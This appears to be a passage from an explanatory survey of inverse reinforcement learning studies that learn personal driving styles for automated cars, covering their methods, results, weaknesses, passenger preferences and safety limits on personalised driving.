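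Two minutes of driving were enough here partly because the car had only five possible actions and the driver was deliberately acting out a style. Later studies took on harder tasks. *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) used a few demonstrations to infer the trade-offs between a planner's costs, then applied them to a robotic car in a parking lot. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) taught simulated cars to drive like "lawful" and "outlaw" drivers and showed the results on a stretch of motorway not used in training.

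### Matching a driver's average features

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration*, proposed that car owners could show the style they want by driving the car themselves. Their method adjusts the weights until the planner's motions have the same average features as the driver's, and they tested it on recordings of real drivers. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, use a similar procedure for following another car. It works as follows:

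1. Divide the recording into short segments and describe the car's motion in each with a smooth curve.
2. Measure the features of the recorded motion, such as squared acceleration and squared deviation from a desired speed, and average them.
3. Give every feature a weight of 1.
4. Keep the car's starting position, speed and acceleration, and find the curve with the lowest cost under the current weights.
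5. Measure the same features on that curve.
6. Raise the weight of each feature that is higher on the curve than in the recording, and lower the weight of each feature that is lower.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the weights settle.

Suppose the driver's average squared acceleration is 2 and average squared speed deviation is 6, while the best curve under equal weights has averages of 4 and 3. The planner accelerates harder than the driver to reach the desired speed sooner. With the step size that Ozkan and colleagues start from, the weight on acceleration rises to 1.11 and the weight on speed deviation falls to 0.83, so the next curve is gentler. In their experiment, the weights settled after about 30 rounds.

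Step 4 takes a shortcut by comparing the driver's features with those of only the best plan, whereas maximum entropy IRL compares them with an average over all plans, weighted by their probabilities. The shortcut works well if the driver's motion is close to the best under some set of weights. If a driver follows plan A half the time and plan B the other half, no single plan from the candidate set matches the average, and the weights keep moving back and forth around a ratio of 5. The shortcut is also slow, as Wu and colleagues' roundabout tests showed, because the planner has to find a new best curve for every segment in every round.

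### Learned weights compared with an engineer's

Rosbach and colleagues at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt compared learned weights for a planner's objective with weights an expert tuned by hand. The planner considers about 4,000 plans at each step, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. Seven of the objective's 12 features describe the car's motion, and the others cover the lanes, the kerbs, the direction of travel and places such as zebra crossings. The researchers switched off detection of other road users, so the experiment covers how someone drives along a road but not how close they drive to other cars.

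For each moment of the recording, the plan closest to the human's motion serves as the demonstration. If even the closest plan is too far from that motion, training leaves the moment out, because the automated car could not have driven that way. This avoids bad targets, but it also removes the moments in which an extreme driver's style is most distinctive.

Rosbach and colleagues trained separate weights for straight and curvy roads and tested them on other stretches of each type. Training from the expert's weights reduced the average distance from the human's path by 22% on the straight stretch and 4% on the curvy one. Training from random weights reduced it by 73% and 43%, but random weights are a very low baseline. The distance also varied less from moment to moment after training.

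The comparison somewhat favours the learned weights because the expert had tuned one set for driving in general, while each learned set was for one type of road. Part of the 22% may come from this specialisation. The study shows that IRL can bring a planner closer to human driving than an expert's tuning did, especially on straight roads. It did not compare one driver with another, so it doesn't show that the weights capture what is distinctive about a person. A follow-up, *Driving Style Encoder* (2019), adapts the reward to the situation.

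### One objective for each driver

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) tested whether drivers need separate objectives. They randomly picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lane, from recordings of a 640 m section of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles between 7:50 and 8:05 am.

Huang and colleagues' objective includes speed, acceleration in both directions, jerk, and the time gaps to the vehicles in front and behind. To measure courtesy, it also adds up how hard other vehicles have to brake because of the car's plan. For each recorded moment, a generator combines eleven target speeds with up to three lanes, and a simple model predicts how the surrounding traffic would react. Training uses the usual maximum entropy method with a small penalty on squared weights. It learns every weight except the one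 on collisions, which Huang and colleagues fixed at −10 for everyone because this matched human driving better than learning it.

The study measured "human likeness" as the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the closest endpoint among the model's three most probable plans. A smaller distance is better.

| Objective | Training scenes (m) | Test scenes (m) | Test scenes with predicted traffic (m) |
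|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each driver | 1.572 | 2.066 | 2.316 |
| Shared by all drivers | 2.231 | 2.681 | 2.722 |

Both had much lower errors than standard formulas for following and lane changing (4.504 m) and than assuming constant speed (4.986 m). The separate objectives beat the shared one by about 0.6 m, a statistically significant difference. In the last column, the model is no longer given the recorded future of the other vehicles and has to predict it, as a real car would. The advantage then shrinks by about a third.

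The design of the test probably exaggerates the advantage. Each vehicle took 50 to 70 seconds to cross the section, and Huang and colleagues divided that time into 50 scenes of five seconds, so each scene must start only about a second after the one before and overlap heavily with it. They chose 35 scenes at random for training and used the other 15 for testing, so almost every test scene shares several seconds with a training scene. They trained the shared objective on 150 scenes of only 20 vehicles, so its training data included no scenes from at least 80 of the 100 drivers.

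A minute of driving on one road is also too little to separate a driver's style from the driver's circumstances. The section includes an exit, and a driver who is about to take it will stay on the right even if the left lanes are faster. The objective has no feature for the destination, so training may attribute that choice to a dislike of sideways acceleration. For one driver, the trained model did represent comfort as the main concern, and it predicted with 88% probability that the driver would stay in lane rather than move to a faster one. The driver did stay in lane, but comfort may not have been the reason. A second recording of the same people on another road would help to settle this, but the data contain only one crossing per vehicle.

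### Distributions over objectives

A shared objective describes an average driver, which can be a poor description of everyone. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore learned several objectives from a mixed set of recordings that didn't identify the drivers. They used 270 trips through roundabouts in Germany and the United States in which drivers interacted little with other traffic, with 210 for training and 60 for testing. The features were acceleration, jerk and deviation from a desired speed.

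One version of the method sorts the trips into three groups with similar features and learns one set of weights for each group. The other learns a separate set of weights for each trip. To predict a new trip, it finds the 19 recorded trips with the most similar features and combines their weights, giving the closest trips the most influence. The average error was 9.91 m with a single objective, 8.67 m with three groups and 6.46 m with the 19 most similar trips.

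Using only the nearest trip gave the best predictions in artificial data without noise, but combining many trips worked better in real data. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement noise and the small number of recordings. The weights from a single trip therefore don't reliably describe its driver.

Ten students who knew the field also watched videos and said what the driver seemed to care about. Their answers matched the groups. But the videos showed driving produced by the learned objectives, so the match confirms that people can tell the objectives apart, not that the original drivers had those preferences.

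Ozkan and colleagues looked for variation within one driver, who followed another car through nine simulator scenarios, 30 times each. The researchers learned separate weights for every three seconds of driving, then fitted a probability distribution to those weights. To imitate the driver, the model draws weights at random from that distribution. On 45 held-out runs, its average speed error was 1.43 m/s, compared with 1.88 m/s for a single set of weights, and its acceleration error was 0.56 m/s², compared with 0.77 m/s².

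The driver's speed varied considerably from run to run even in the same scenario, so we should expect some variation in the weights. But three seconds of data is very little for estimating four weights, so part of the spread may come from estimation error. Ozkan and colleagues also use different features for steady following, unsteady following and free driving, so the driver has no single set of weights across traffic conditions.

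One of their features shows how a preference can disappear from the weights. It measures how far the gap departs from a desired gap, which depends on the average time gap the driver kept in that stretch of the recording. A tailgater who always keeps half a second and a careful driver who always keeps two seconds could both get a high weight on this feature. They would differ in the desired gap, which comes from simple measurement and not from IRL.

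### Personalised driving in 2025 and 2026

*Human-like decision making for automated vehicles using driving style-guided inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, learns one reward for each group of drivers with a distinctive style. It first balances the data so that common styles don't dominate. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real control hardware to a simulated environment, its human-likeness error was 1.01 m. That is about half the error that Huang and colleagues reported, but the two tests used different set-ups, so comparing the figures doesn't show which method is better. Each decision took 0.99 seconds on average. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 30 m in that time, so the method would need to be faster to handle a sudden cut-in.

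Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, infer an objective for a different purpose, which is to predict other vehicles. They describe each driver by an angle α and the reward

cos α × reward for oneself + sin α × reward for everyone,

the same form as the target in Koev's penalty for considerate driving. Bayesian IRL estimates the angle from a vehicle's recent motion, and a separate generative model uses it to predict where the vehicle will go. With only one number to learn, a few seconds of driving can be informative, but the designer has to define both rewards in advance. The basic version of the formula also includes a penalty on α², which pulls the estimate towards 0°, or pure self-interest, when the evidence is weak.

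Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *STAGE*, don't infer an objective at all. They train a network to imitate recorded driving and give it a style value as an extra input. Someone in the car can then move a slider to make the driving more or less aggressive. To learn the scale, the network compares pairs of recorded moments using the formula

P(first is more aggressive) = exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)),

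where V₁ and V₂ are the style values of the two moments. This resembles the formula for choosing between two plans in maximum entropy IRL, but the values express aggressiveness and not how good a plan is. The comparisons come from a hand-written score that rises with speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 m, it also rises as the distance shrinks and as the car moves away from the lane line.

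A slider is easier to use than a set of weights, and users don't have to demonstrate their own style by driving. But the scale depends on the hand-written score. Because speed counts as aggressive on any road, calm motorway driving could score as more aggressive than tailgating in a town. Liu and colleagues say that users can change the rule or replace it with human judgements. Even then, the network would contain no explicit trade-off for an engineer to check, such as how much speed the car would give up for an extra second of following gap.

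### Whether the weights describe the driver

A driving style is supposed to be stable, so drivers should differ more from each other than one driver does from trip to trip. Testing this requires recordings of many people on several trips each, preferably on different roads.

| Study | Whose driving | Used for learning | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | One researcher playing five parts | 2 minutes for each style | The same simulated motorway |
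| Rosbach and colleagues | Human driving, other traffic ignored | One straight and one curvy stretch | Other stretches of the same types |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 motorists, once each | 35 scenes from about a minute | 15 overlapping scenes from the same minute |
| Sun and colleagues | Unidentified drivers at roundabouts | 210 trips | 60 other trips |
| Ozkan and colleagues | One driver in a simulator | 225 runs | 45 more runs of the same scenarios |

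None of these studies can compare both drivers and occasions. Huang and colleagues can compare only drivers, and Ozkan and colleagues only occasions. A better test would be to learn each person's objective on one road and use it to predict that person's driving on another road a week later. If the person's own objective predicted their driving better than other people's objectives did, it would have captured something stable about that person.

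It is also unclear how much IRL helps to tell styles apart. Sun and colleagues formed their three groups from speed, acceleration and jerk before they applied IRL, so those features alone had separated the styles. A table of each driver's average speed, gap and braking might do as well. IRL can add a prediction of how the driver would trade these off. For example, a planner can't determine from a driver's average gap of 1.5 seconds whether to keep that gap when doing so means driving 5 m/s slower, but it can from the weights IRL learns. The fairest test of IRL is therefore how well it predicts unfamiliar trade-offs, but most of these studies tested it on situations much like those in training.

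The weights are even weaker evidence of motives. As with the pairs (6, 1) and (100, 1) in the motorway example, very different weights can produce the same driving. Someone may keep a long gap because they fear a collision, because their brakes are poor or because they want to save fuel. If the objective has a feature for only one of these reasons, that feature's weight will reflect the gap whatever the real reason. This matters little if the car only has to copy the driver in familiar traffic, but it matters more if an insurer or a manufacturer treats a low weight on distance as evidence of recklessness.

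### Why a style can be accurate and unacceptable

Levine and Koltun's simulated tailgater showed that IRL can copy bad habits as well as good ones. Suppose one driver always follows plan A and another always tailgates, as in plan C. Weights of (6, 1) give A a probability of 0.55, and weights of (0.5, 1) give C a probability of 0.50. The method fits the tailgater almost as well as the careful driver, and the two likelihoods don't indicate which one a car should copy.

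Combining demonstrations from many drivers doesn't solve the problem, because a common habit can still be unacceptable. If most people on a busy motorway keep short gaps, an objective learned from all of them will favour short gaps.

Style and acceptability also involve different people. A driver can reasonably decide how much jolting to accept in order to arrive sooner. But a short gap also puts the people in the car ahead at risk, and they haven't agreed to it. The driver's recordings show only how the driver weighed that risk.

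### Whether passengers want their own style

Personalised driving is usually based on the assumption that people want a car to drive as they do. Liu and colleagues make this assumption explicit, arguing that a car that drives very differently from a person may lose the user's trust and prompt them to take over.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption that people want an autonomous car to copy their own driving style. In a small simulator study, people first drove themselves and later experienced several automated styles, including their own. They tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own. They also preferred the style they believed was theirs, although they actually drove more aggressively. The preferred style depended on the situation, so one setting for the whole trip may not suit anyone.

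Drivers don't always prefer a cautious style. In *Driving comfort, enjoyment and acceptance of automated driving*, Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018) had 20 younger and 20 older drivers drive in a simulator and then try automated styles that were more or less similar to their own. The younger group was more comfortable with familiar styles, but the older group preferred unfamiliar ones, which tended to be faster than their current driving. This may be because older people slow down to compensate for slower reactions, which an automated car doesn't need to do.

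Both studies used simulators, where mistakes can't hurt anyone, so people may want more caution on a real road. But both found that a person's driving can be a poor guide to what they want as a passenger. IRL would reproduce the aggressive driving that Basu and colleagues' participants didn't want and the slow driving that the older drivers in the other study didn't want. Better demonstrations wouldn't help, because the demonstrations already show accurately how people drive, which isn't how they want to be driven.

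A car could instead learn from its passengers' reactions. If a passenger tries plans A and B and prefers A, the car can fit the weights to that choice with the usual exponential formula, without the passenger having to drive. A slider for driving style is simpler still. Both methods draw on the experience of being driven, but neither shows whether the passenger's choice is safe.

### Personal styles within fixed safety limits

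One response is to let people choose a style only among plans that meet limits set for every car. Suppose the limits reject any plan that is more than 0.5 seconds too close or more than 5 m/s below the speed limit. This rules out plans C and D for everyone. A careful driver with weights of (6, 1) gets plan A, and the tailgater, with weights of (0.5, 1), now gets plan B.

This arrangement lets passengers avoid a ride that feels too slow or too jerky, while giving other road users the same minimum protection whoever is in the car. IRL also only has to rank acceptable plans, which is the part of the task for which good driving provides the most evidence. Existing systems come close to this arrangement. The planner that Rosbach and colleagues used applies separate constraints to the plan it finally selects, and Huang and colleagues gave every driver the same fixed penalty for collisions.

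The main objection is that a minimum can become the normal way of driving. Suppose the generator adds a plan exactly at the limit, 0.5 seconds too close and 0.77 m/s below the speed limit. The tailgater gives this plan a penalty of 1.02 points, against 1.1 for B, so the car chooses it. It would do the same in every similar scene, leaving no margin for errors in its traffic forecasts. Engineers who set a limit for occasional use would have to make it stricter if some cars would drive at it all day. But a stricter limit leaves fewer plans to choose from, and Motional's road tests suggest that a strict filter can make a car slower and less comfortable.

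Limits on single plans may also miss harm that builds up over many plans. A car that repeatedly merges just ahead of others, so that they have to brake gently, may never break a rule about gaps or collisions. The courtesy feature in Huang and colleagues' objective would register the braking, but if its weight is part of the personal style, an inconsiderate owner's car would drive inconsiderately too. Designers can avoid this by personalising only the weights that mainly affect the people inside, such as those on jerk and acceleration, and fixing the weights that affect others. The two sets of weights can't be fully separated, because gentle braking is comfortable for the passengers but has to start earlier, which can hold up the traffic behind.
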